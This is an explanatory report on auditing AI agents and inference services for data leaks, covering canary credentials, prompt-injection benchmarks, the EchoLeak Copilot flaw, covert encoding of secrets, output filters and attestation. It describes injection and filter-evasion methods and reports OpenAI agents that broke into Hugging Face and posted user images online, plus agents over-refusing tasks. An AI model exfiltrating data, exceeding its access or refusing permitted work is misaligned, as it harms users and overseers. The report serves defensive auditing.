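A stolen key does not always identify who stole it. Dragos's best evidence against a particular provider came from keys it had sent only to that provider. When a prompt passes through several resellers, the auditor may be able to say only that the leak happened somewhere along the route.

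### What an unused canary leaves open

A thief may well copy a prompt and never try the credential planted in it, because prompts have other uses. A company might collect them as training data or study them to learn about a competitor, and neither use requires logging in to anything. A data broker would value the medical note in the insurer's assistant even if it contained no password.

Let *c* be the share of prompts that somebody copies, and *u* the chance that a thief tries a copied secret while the auditor is watching. Each canary then goes off with probability *c* × *u*. If 3,000 canaries stay silent, the earlier calculation for clean tests puts *c* × *u* below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This means that at most about 0.1% of prompts are being copied if thieves try every secret, but as many as 10% could be if they try only one in a hundred. The auditor can't observe *u* directly,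 so silent canaries put no firm limit on copying.

Timing makes the problem worse. Nearly two million prompts, spread evenly over 2,000 routes, come to about 1,000 per route, or roughly seven a day. A theft lasting one hour could easily happen between two prompts.

A delay can also hide a leak. Someone might store a prompt for a year before searching it for passwords, and the auditor may have stopped watching by then.

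Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) propose hiding identifiers in realistic documents and checking for them where files enter an AI service. This can reveal that a sensitive document is on its way to the service without anyone having to use a secret, but it can't follow copies made afterwards.

### How far to trust the study

Dragos has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells network monitoring, threat detection and other security products. In the title of the post, Moore tells readers that their AI supply chain "needs canaries". McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software that blocks secrets before they reach a model, and recommends that software in its article on the study. Both companies gain if customers are worried, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

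Dragos also withheld the names of the breached providers. This may protect their customers while repairs continue, but it prevents other researchers from testing the same companies, so the evidence for the three breaches remains largely Dragos's own account.

Other parts of the study have better support. MiniMax admitted that its system opened the links, and Together AI reported that an outsider had taken decoy credentials. Both companies had reason to play the matter down, so their admissions are more convincing than another statement from Dragos would be.

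OpenRouter says it is adapting the method to run such tests continuously and is checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. These tests would give the market a second source of results, although OpenRouter makes money by sending customers to the providers it would test.

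## Testing whether AI agents disclose data to the wrong party

A canary credential can reveal a leak only after somebody has copied the prompt. An agent can also send data out itself, such as in an email or a web form. An auditor can test for this before the agent handles anyone's real data. If the insurer's assistant can read a customer's files and contact clinics, the auditor puts invented files in a copy of the system and checks where the assistant sends their contents.

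### How an agent test works

*AgentDojo* (2024) set out a design that many later tests have reused. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel service and the team chat program Slack. A test has five steps:

1. The auditor fills the simulated workplace with invented private data.
2. The agent receives an ordinary task. One example in the *AgentDojo* documentation is to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to Alice.
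3. In some runs, the auditor hides a prompt injection in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a shared file. The attacker's goal might be to have the messages from every Slack channel posted on an outside website.
4. The agent works with simulated tools until it finishes or gives up.
5. A program checks whether the data reached the outsider and whether the agent completed its original task.

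The last step is to check what changed in the simulated workplace, such as whether an email was sent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on a second language model as a judge. AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious goal as an ordinary task. If the agent fails even then, the auditor can't count its failure under attack as resistance, because the agent lacks the skill to carry out the goal.

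Auditors can also detect leaks by monitoring network traffic. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a small open model contacted the attacker's server in nearly nine out of ten runs when it read web pages containing injections, and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. By the earlier calculation for clean tests, the false alarm rate is below about 2.5%, though only for that model.

Companies can build a similar test for their own assistants. In *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, Kota (2026) suggests putting a made-up secret in a private document and a harmless instruction in a public one, then asking the assistant a question that should make it retrieve both documents. The secret should not appear in the answer, in a link or in a tool call. Kota recommends repeating the test whenever the model, the document search or the access rules change.

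### Why attack success needs a second number

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the system did what the attacker wanted. The task completion rate, which many papers call utility, is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent carried out correctly. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks, so the attack success rate means little without the task completion rate.

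Refusals can also make an agent's leak rate misleadingly low in tests without an attacker. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks and counted how often each one disclosed something inappropriate. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 18.8%, but GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of the tasks, compared with 1.7% for Claude. To correct for this, Goel and Gurevych divided each agent's leak rate by the share of tasks it did not refuse, which gave 14.0% for Claude and 32.4% for GPT-5.4.

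Some defences also look better than they are if the auditor reports only leaks. Goel and Gurevych tried a filter that removed sensitive details from three agents' drafts. Average leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but task completion also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter deleted details that the recipient needed.

A high task completion rate doesn't show that an agent protects data, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest completion rate of the 15 agents, 96.6%, and leaked data in 98.3% of tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that most leaks happened on steps where the agent did its job but shared more than the recipient was allowed to know. An ordinary functional test would have counted those steps as successes.

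An agent could also do well on a simple security test by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer suite, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful and the tasks take longer. An agent that ignores all such instructions would probably fail more tasks in AgentDyn.

### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential data to an outsider. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the flaw in detail in *EchoLeak*.

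The attacker only had to email the employee instructions worded like normal business text. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email, it could follow the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The app loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried the details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything and might have noticed only what looked like a broken image.

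Anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf was at risk, including internal files and messages. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft said that customers did not need to act and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began removing certain links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it.

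The title of their paper calls EchoLeak the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of its kind. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also let an attacker use an email to take data from the inbox, but only if the user clicked a link. A researcher discovered that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

EchoLeak shows how much of the system a test has to cover. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so an auditor who checked only for outgoing messages would have missed the leak, which happened when the app loaded an image while displaying the answer. The image request went through a Microsoft Teams service, so it would have appeared in a traffic capture as a connection to Microsoft, and an auditor who looked only for unfamiliar destinations would also have missed it.

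### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo started with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and the original paper called its attacks "relatively simple". The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations of a task and an attack, but developers can train a model to resist the attacks on a fixed list of any size, and a real attacker can look for new ones.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured this effect in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases on the office tasks they had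 held back for testing. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack settings, which they weren't designed for.

Repeating an attack also helps the attacker, because a model can respond differently to the same text. When CAISI tried each of five malicious goals once, the average success rate was 57%. With 25 attempts per goal, the average rose to 80%. Success rates also varied widely between goals. A complicated goal, which included emailing out the user's five largest files, rarely succeeded but would have done far more damage than sending one harmless email. An audit for data leaks should therefore report results for goals that involve taking data separately from the others.

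An auditor can't use the success rate of single attempts to calculate how often repeated attempts will succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single attempt at a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, as the earlier calculation for clean tests assumed, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time, but the measured rate was 63%. Some attacks probably fail no matter how often the attacker repeats them, so the auditor has to run repeated attempts and count the successes.

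Adaptive attackers have also beaten many defences against prompt injection and related attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one earlier team bypassed 12 defences and another bypassed all eight it tried. In the paper's own tests, an adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds to query the defended agent and improve the attack, while a non-adaptive attacker uses one fixed pop-up and web page.

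People can also act as adaptive attackers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

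Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants still attacked it successfully in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, so many scenarios that look safe on a single attempt were vulnerable to someone who kept trying. However, participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers often lack this information. Many of the harmful actions, such as marking an important email as read, were also not data leaks.

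CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded when the researchers replayed them on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had beaten Claude worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An auditor who tests a robust model with attacks collected on a weaker one will therefore overestimate its security.

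Developers have also moved away from fixed lists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped two older sets of prompt injection tests because recent models passed nearly all of them, and that it now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Injections hidden in outside content succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September. However, OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so an attacker with different methods might do better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in test environments and do not give the chance of a real breach.

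### Oversharing without an attacker

Many leaks happen without an attacker, because an agent can misjudge what a recipient should know. Researchers often define these leaks using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which somebody originally shared it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may reasonably share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. Under this definition, an auditor can't just search for a list of secret items, since the same sentence may be fine in one message and a leak in another.

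Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, tested a narrower rule, that an agent should use private information only if the task requires it. They ran agents on working copies of a forum, an online shop and the software platform GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat or email thread containing the necessary details and unrelated private facts. In one example, the agent had to approve a colleague's code, and the chat also mentioned somebody's upcoming absence.

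An agent built on GPT-4o disclosed irrelevant private facts in 36% of tasks and completed 46%. One built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed them in 10% and completed 35%. Most leaks occurred when agents wrote long texts. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Adding privacy instructions and worked examples to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's leak rate to 8.5%, but the agent also completed slightly fewer tasks.

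AgentDAM also compared this behaviour with the models' answers when asked whether sharing a fact would be appropriate. The paper concludes that models look much more careful when asked than they are in practice, but its comparison seems to use the task completion scores instead of the privacy scores. With the privacy scores from the main results, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o, which answered correctly 92% of the time but protected the data in only 64% of tasks. It does not hold for Llama 3.3, which answered correctly 82% of the time and protected the data in 88% of tasks. Asking a model is therefore a poor substitute for running the agent, because its answers can overstate or understate how well it protects data.

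Goel and Gurevych's AgentCIBench is a harder test. It gives the agent the contents of six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list, and marks which items the agent's message must include and which it must leave out. The 15 agents tested leaked data in 67.9% of tasks on average, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. These rates are higher than in normal use because the researchers had searched for tasks on which other models overshared. They recommend using the results to rank agents, not to estimate how often agents leak data in practice.

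In this main test, the agents read the apps' contents as text and wrote only the final message. When the researchers had two Claude models operate the apps on screen, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked data in six of the 14 runs in which it produced a message. This is well above its 14% leak rate in the main test, but 14 runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Whether an agent has leaked data can be debatable, as one of those runs shows. A user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send the remaining items to Nora, who wanted a status update. Claude sent all 12 items, including reminders about a vet and a dry cleaner. The test counted this as a serious leak, because a colleague doesn't need to know about personal errands. But nothing on the list had been ticked off, so Claude followed the request literally. Goel and Gurevych accept that such judgements vary between cultures, organisations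 and users.

In AgentCIBench, a simple instruction to name the recipient and consider what was appropriate for that person cut the average leak rate on attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2% across three models, and task completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. In *GapLeak* (2026), similar instructions only partly reduced disclosure and made agents complete fewer tasks. Agents in its tests searched more sensitive sources when they lacked a piece of information, and were then persuaded by manipulated websites to reveal what they had found. Instructions probably work better when nobody is trying to make the agent overshare.

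### Secrets that an answer reveals without stating them

AgentDAM and AgentCIBench check the agent's output for the private item, either word for word or in paraphrase. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* tested whether a model can give away a secret without stating it. The researchers told eight commercial models to protect a random number and then asked them to do unrelated tasks, such as writing a list of numbers. None of the models revealed the secret in 160 direct requests.

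To recover the number anyway, the researchers took the role of an attacker who can query the same model freely. They put known secrets into its prompt, collected its replies and trained a small language model, the decoder, to predict each secret from the replies. They then ran the decoder on replies produced with secrets they had held back from training. For each model and secret length, they used 1,000 secrets and ten replies per prompt.

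| Length of secret | Best result | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Always correct for six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Whole number always correct for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole number correct in 82% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

Two smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, resisted much better. They leaked some information about short secrets, but the decoder did no better than chance on four-digit ones.

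The four-digit result is the most impressive because most of the four-digit secrets in the test were new to the decoder. It had almost certainly seen every two-digit number in training, since there are only 100 of them. All these figures are best cases because the researchers picked the prompt and decoder that worked best for each model. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing about the secret number.

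According to the researchers, the leak occurs because the models avoid the number they have to protect. Suppose a model must keep 47 private. Someone who asks it for many lists of two-digit numbers can identify 47 if it hardly ever appears. The researchers measured this avoidance as 1 − *P*(secret)/*P*(uniform), where *P*(secret) is how often the model writes the protected number and *P*(uniform) is how often it would appear if all numbers of that length were equally likely. A score of 1 means the model never writes it. Searching the output for the secret can't detect this kind of leak, because the model reveals the number by leaving it out.

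Several results support the explanation. Models that avoided the number more also tended to leak more, although this was mainly due to the gap between the two resistant models and the rest. When the prompt contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the protected one. More forceful instructions could also increase leakage. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits recovered rose from 5% with a one-line instruction to 64% with a long confidentiality policy.

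A second experiment is closer to the insurer's assistant. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 personal facts about a fictional user, such as health conditions, and asked it to do routine writing tasks. A decoder predicted whether a given fact had been in the prompt. It detected 64% of the facts that were present but also wrongly flagged about 32% of those that were absent. When the researchers made the decoder as cautious as a judge that only reads the text, it detected 14% of the facts, compared with the judge's 8%. The leak was much weaker than with numbers, and the experiment covered only one model and one user profile.

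In the last experiment, the attacker used a prompt injection to make a personal assistant hide a nine-digit US Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of its text. The attacker recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude also wrote the number openly in 69 trials, so a simple search would have caught it. Gemini never did, so the same search would have found no leak.

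As an attack, the method works only if the attacker knows the length of the secret number and the system's instructions single out the value to protect. A general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. An auditor can easily meet both conditions and could train a decoder on the system under test. But if that decoder finds nothing, a better one might still detect a leak.

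### Why scores from different suites do not compare

The main suites report percentages that look alike but measure different things.

| Test | Size | Attacker | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as run by CAISI | Office tasks held back for the test | Experts targeting one model | Malicious goals achieved | 81%, or 11% with older attacks |
| AgentDAM | 246 tasks | None | Tasks with an unnecessary disclosure | 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 36% for GPT-4o |
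| Competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues | 41 scenarios, about 272,000 attempts | 464 people | Attempts that succeeded, usually without the user noticing | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| AgentCIBench | 117 tasks | None | Tasks with an inappropriate disclosure | 13.7% to 98.3% |

A company could truthfully quote very different attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the test method. The rate was 0.5% in the competition, which counted every failed experiment by every participant. Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model, and 2.5% of them worked on Claude. In Gray Swan's separate test with strong attacks, the rate was 4.7% with one attempt and 63% with 100.

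Rankings can also change between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the worst score in the competition, but when the researchers replayed the successful attacks, Qwen3 VL failed more often (53%, against 45% for Gemini). The replayed collection contained more attacks from some models than from others, and competition participants chose where to spend their time.

Test settings can also differ from the ones people use. The competition ran most models without step-by-step reasoning, which many users leave on. Kimi K2 was the only model on which the researchers later replayed attacks in both modes, and it resisted better with reasoning. Developers also choose which numbers to publish. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one showed how attack success grows with repeated attempts, or how it changes when the product's safeguards are off.

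To compare two agents fairly, an auditor would have to run both on the same tasks with the same tools and safeguards, and give the attacker the same number of attempts against each. The attacker would also need equal time to adapt to each agent, because attack texts developed against one may miss the other's weaknesses.

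## Checking the operator's logs and server software

Tests with invented files show how an agent might treat real ones, but an auditor needs the operator's records to find out what happened to the real files. The auditor may also want to know which software the operator's servers run, because that software controls whether a prompt is stored or forwarded. An operator can refuse or limit access to this information.

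### Reading an agent's logs

An agent's log lists its steps in order. A useful entry records the time, the model version, the tool the agent called, the text it sent and the tool's reply. For the insurer's assistant, one entry might show a search for nearby clinics, and the next might show the assistant typing the customer's diagnosis into a booking form. A reviewer would list the outside destinations, search the data sent to each one, and read the surrounding steps to judge whether the customer had authorised the transfer.

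Logs cover situations that nobody thought to test. But they reveal a leak only after it has happened, and only if the operator recorded the right event. For instance, a log of Copilot's tool calls might not have shown the image request that leaked data in the EchoLeak flaw.

The volume of the logs also makes rare leaks hard to find. Suppose an operator's agents take a billion steps in a month and 100 of those steps leak data. A program that catches all 100 but wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand would raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alert in 10,000 would be real. The operator could narrow the search to steps that send data outside, but someone would still have to decide which alerts to read.

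Detailed logs can themselves leak. In the November breach at NEAR AI, the intruder took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system. Logs also contained two customers' API keys, which programs use to log in to the service. An operator that has promised zero data retention can't keep the full text of prompts for a reviewer to read later.

### The user images that OpenAI's agents posted

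On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reports that the company had found 53 cases in which agents took images that users had put into ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites. This was exfiltration, a leak in which a system actively sends data to an outside destination. The agents used unlisted links, so the images would not have been easy to find without the address.

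OpenAI had the images because the users had not opted out of training. That permission did not cover publishing them, which OpenAI called "not an appropriate use of this data". OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts unless an administrator opts in.

Before training, OpenAI removes account details and runs a filter that strips out names, contact details and account numbers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. The company said it could not link the leaked images to accounts. This makes it harder for a stranger to identify the users, but it also prevents OpenAI from notifying them individually. Removing account details may not make an image anonymous, since a photograph can show a face or a letter. OpenAI declined to say whether the images identified real people or were AI-generated, according to The Jerusalem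 Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

The images were discovered during a review that began after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the images about two months later and said the full investigation could take months more. It would not say when the agents had posted the images, only that they did so before it added new safeguards in response to the breach. Outsiders therefore can't work out how long the images were online or how long the company took to notice them.

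*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly blamed the slow pace on the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs". At 2,500 characters a page, one petabyte of plain text would fill about 400 billion pages. This comparison is rough because logs also contain code and images, but no team could read that much. Reviewers have to rely on automated searches, so the 53 cases OpenAI had found by September may not be the total.

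OpenAI notified dozens of third parties, including governments, universities and public agencies, whose websites or services its models might have affected. The company cautioned that a notification did not necessarily mean there had been a significant security incident. It also worked with the image hosts, which had removed most of the images by the time of the disclosure.

Recording suspicious activity doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, weeks before the breach. OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An auditor should ask to see the alerts and what happened after each one.

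How OpenAI classified the breach may also have affected what it looked for. OpenAI first treated it mainly as a cybersecurity breach and later concluded that it was part of a wider pattern of models using unacceptable methods to complete difficult tasks. Investigators assessing the damage from one break-in have less reason to search other agents' logs for uploads. In October, OpenAI disclosed seven incidents of model misbehaviour, including access to non-public data, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026).

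Outsiders found some of the agents' activity without OpenAI's logs. The research organisation Transluce said it had uncovered details about agents that breached an Australian government website. The startup Parse studied nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created in July. An auditor can compare public traces like these with the operator's account, but an outsider would have had little chance of finding 53 images behind unlisted links.

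### Filters that search outgoing data

An operator can also use a pattern-matching filter to check outgoing text for sensitive data. The filter searches for the typical form of such data, such as the three groups of digits in a US Social Security number, or for exact entries on a list. If it finds a match, it blocks the message or alerts someone. The operator can install the filter without changing the model, and an auditor can test it with invented records.

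Suppose that the insurer's filter looks for the word "epilepsy" and for nine-digit policy numbers.

| Outgoing text | Contains private data? | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Epilepsy, policy 402718365" | Yes | Blocks it |
| "Policy four zero two, seven one eight, three six five" | Yes | Lets it through |
| "The customer takes tablets to prevent seizures" | Yes | Lets it through |
| "Your parcel number is 881204573" | No | Blocks it |

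The filter misses the policy number when the agent writes it in words, because it searches for digits, and it misses the diagnosis because the sentence paraphrases it. The operator could add both phrases to the filter, but there are far too many other ways to word the same information to list them all. A broader filter would also block more harmless messages, like the one about the parcel. The filter that Goel and Gurevych tested similarly deleted details that recipients needed.

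Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, likewise note that someone stealing model weights can easily evade a pattern filter by turning numbers into words or spreading the data over several tokens. They also discuss filters based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

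A long string of scrambled characters has a high perplexity, so this filter can catch some encoded data that contains no familiar pattern. It would probably let through the sentence about seizures, which is ordinary English. It can also miss encoded data that an adversary hides in natural-sounding text, as in the earlier experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Social Security number.

To limit covert theft of a model's weights, Rinberg and colleagues propose re-checking a server's outputs against what the model should have produced.

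A filter alert is useful evidence of a possible leak, but a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the filter may miss data that doesn't match its patterns. An audit report should list the patterns the filter covers, its results on paraphrased and encoded records, and the share of harmless messages it blocked.

### Labels that follow private data

A data-flow label avoids the problem of wording because it depends on where data came from. When an agent receives a piece of data, the system attaches a label stating who may read it. Everything the agent produces from that data inherits the restriction. Computer scientists have studied this approach, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

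Let *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*) be the sets of people allowed to read items *a* and *b*. A message based on both items gets the label *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*), the people allowed to read both. Suppose only the customer and the insurer's staff may read the medical note, while anyone may read a clinic's opening hours. If the assistant uses both to write to the clinic, only the customer and the staff may read the message, so the system blocks it or asks the customer for permission. Replacing "epilepsy" with "seizures" doesn't change the label, because the label depends on which items the message is based on, not on its wording.

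A language model can use anything in its prompt when it writes the next word, so once it has read the note, the system has to assume that all its later output might contain information from the note. After reading a few private files, the agent may be unable to send anything to anyone. Two designs from 2025 reduce this problem by controlling what the main model reads.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a defense that divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request, but not the contents of untrusted documents, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The reading model extracts information from the documents but can't call any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the operator's rules before every tool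 call.

For example, a user might ask an agent to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model writes the steps for finding the address and sending the document. It never reads the notes, so an attacker who has altered them can't add another step. The attacker could still replace Bob's address with another, but the software would check whether that address is allowed to receive the document and could block the email.

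In a revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design, which prevents documents from changing the agent's plan. For instance, an agent may need to read a document before it can decide what to do next.

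*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES gives data one label for who may read it and another for whether it comes from a trusted source. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store the text in a variable that the main model can pass to another tool without reading. If the agent needs a fact from the text, a separate model reads it and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which is too short to contain an injected instruction. In the AgentDojo tests, hiding text this way let an agent securely complete a wider range of tasks.

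The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES hold whatever the attacker writes, unlike a low attack success rate. But they protect data only if the labels and rules are right. If somebody at the insurer marks the folder of medical notes as public, the system will release the notes without an alert. An auditor would therefore need to check who assigns the labels, what label new data gets by default, and which transfers the software blocked or a user approved.

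The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users who see too many permission requests may start accepting them without reading, which would weaken the protection. It also acknowledges that an agent's actions can reveal information even when no message contains it. For example, if an agent contacts a website only when a customer has a certain illness, the website's owner could infer the illness from the visit.

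Labels also don't specify how much a permitted recipient needs to know. In the AgentCIBench example, if a label had allowed Nora to read the whole to-do list, the system would have let Claude's message through.

### How attestation works

Logs, filters and labels all run on the operator's computers, and the operator could change them after the auditor leaves. Attestation lets a customer check which software a server is running each time before sending it a prompt. It works as follows:

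1. The operator starts the software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware protects. The processor encrypts the memory so that other software on the server, including the operator's own, can't read it.
2. The hardware computes a measurement of the software, which is a cryptographic fingerprint. Changing a single character of the software produces a completely different fingerprint.
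3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that the customer can trace back to the chip's maker. The signed statement also includes an encryption key that belongs to the protected machine.
4. The customer's app checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log of approved software.
5. If it finds a match, the app encrypts the prompt with the machine's key. Companies that relay the prompt see only encrypted text.

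*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how outsiders can use the same evidence later. If the operator has published its source code, an auditor can build the software, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one the hardware signed. The auditor can then read the code to see whether it stores prompts or sends them elsewhere. The public log should keep old entries, so that an operator can't run different software for a day and erase the evidence.

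An auditor who finds nothing in the server's code that stores prompts, and confirms that the server ran exactly that code, has a technical reason to believe a promise of zero data retention. This is much stronger evidence than a privacy policy, and neither traffic capture nor an unused canary credential can provide it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced a system of this kind in June 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle itself. Its post *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes servers that use Apple's own chips and are supposed to delete a user's data after answering the request. Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a running server and allowed only predefined log entries to leave the machine.

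Apple records the measurement of each production version in a public log from which it can't remove entries. A user's device won't send a request to a server whose measurement is not in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software within 90 days of each log entry for researchers to inspect. It later released a virtual version of the system that researchers could run on a Mac.

The log makes it harder for Apple to change the software secretly. To copy one customer's prompts, Apple would have to run software that the customer's device would reject, or put the altered version in the log, where researchers could find it. Researchers might still need time to find the change, because Apple can use the software before publishing it. Customers also have to trust Apple's hardware, because Apple designs both the chip that signs the measurement and the device that checks it.

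Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice advertise attested inference as a service. NEAR AI says that the browser maker Brave verifies its service and uses it for the assistant Leo. Miller reports that OpenAI was also testing private inference in November 2026. Events that month showed several ways data can leak from such a service without anyone forging a signature.

### Phala's November breach

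Phala runs only private inference on protected hardware. Miller wrote that it was apparently one of the three unnamed providers that OpenRouter removed. According to Miller, OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, which was most of its traffic, and sent none after 11 November.

The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so it lacked the protection that Phala advertised. The attack also depended on a weakness in Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware. In a summary of the incident reports, Miller concludes that the hardware should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

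Attestation can protect a prompt only if a failed check stops the prompt from being sent. In Apple's design, the user's device enforces this. A customer who sends an ordinary request through a router usually doesn't see the server's signed statement and depends on the companies along the route to check it. A "private" label next to a model's name therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the server handling a particular request.

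An audit of the settings could have found this weakness. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode. Auditors should look for bypass modes and confirm that a server without valid attestation can't receive customers' prompts.

An earlier incident at Phala exposed data through a flaw in the interface that customers use to manage their protected machines. The company found and fixed the flaw on 1 June 2026, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026). An attacker had used it to change a script that runs when a machine starts, so that the script copied the machine's secrets to the attacker's server. Phala reported that the hardware and the chain of attestation were unaffected. A customer who checked only the hardware's signatures would have had no reason to suspect a theft.

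### Flaws in software that passes the check

The attestation measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is secure. NEAR AI's servers used SGLang to serve models inside the protected environment. SGLang had an administrative function that could run new code, and NEAR AI had not set the password meant to protect it. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached such a function through a second flaw in the company's own software, and attestation could still correctly identify the vulnerable program during the intrusion.

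Outsiders almost prevented this using public evidence. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of versions of the server software since July. In August it noted the missing password, and in September it noted that only one piece of NEAR AI's software kept outside requests from reaching the administrative functions. It missed the function that could run code and the flaw that let an outside request through. Teemoon could not have found this much if NEAR AI had published nothing, but its reviews also show that an audit can describe most of a weakness without recognising the danger.

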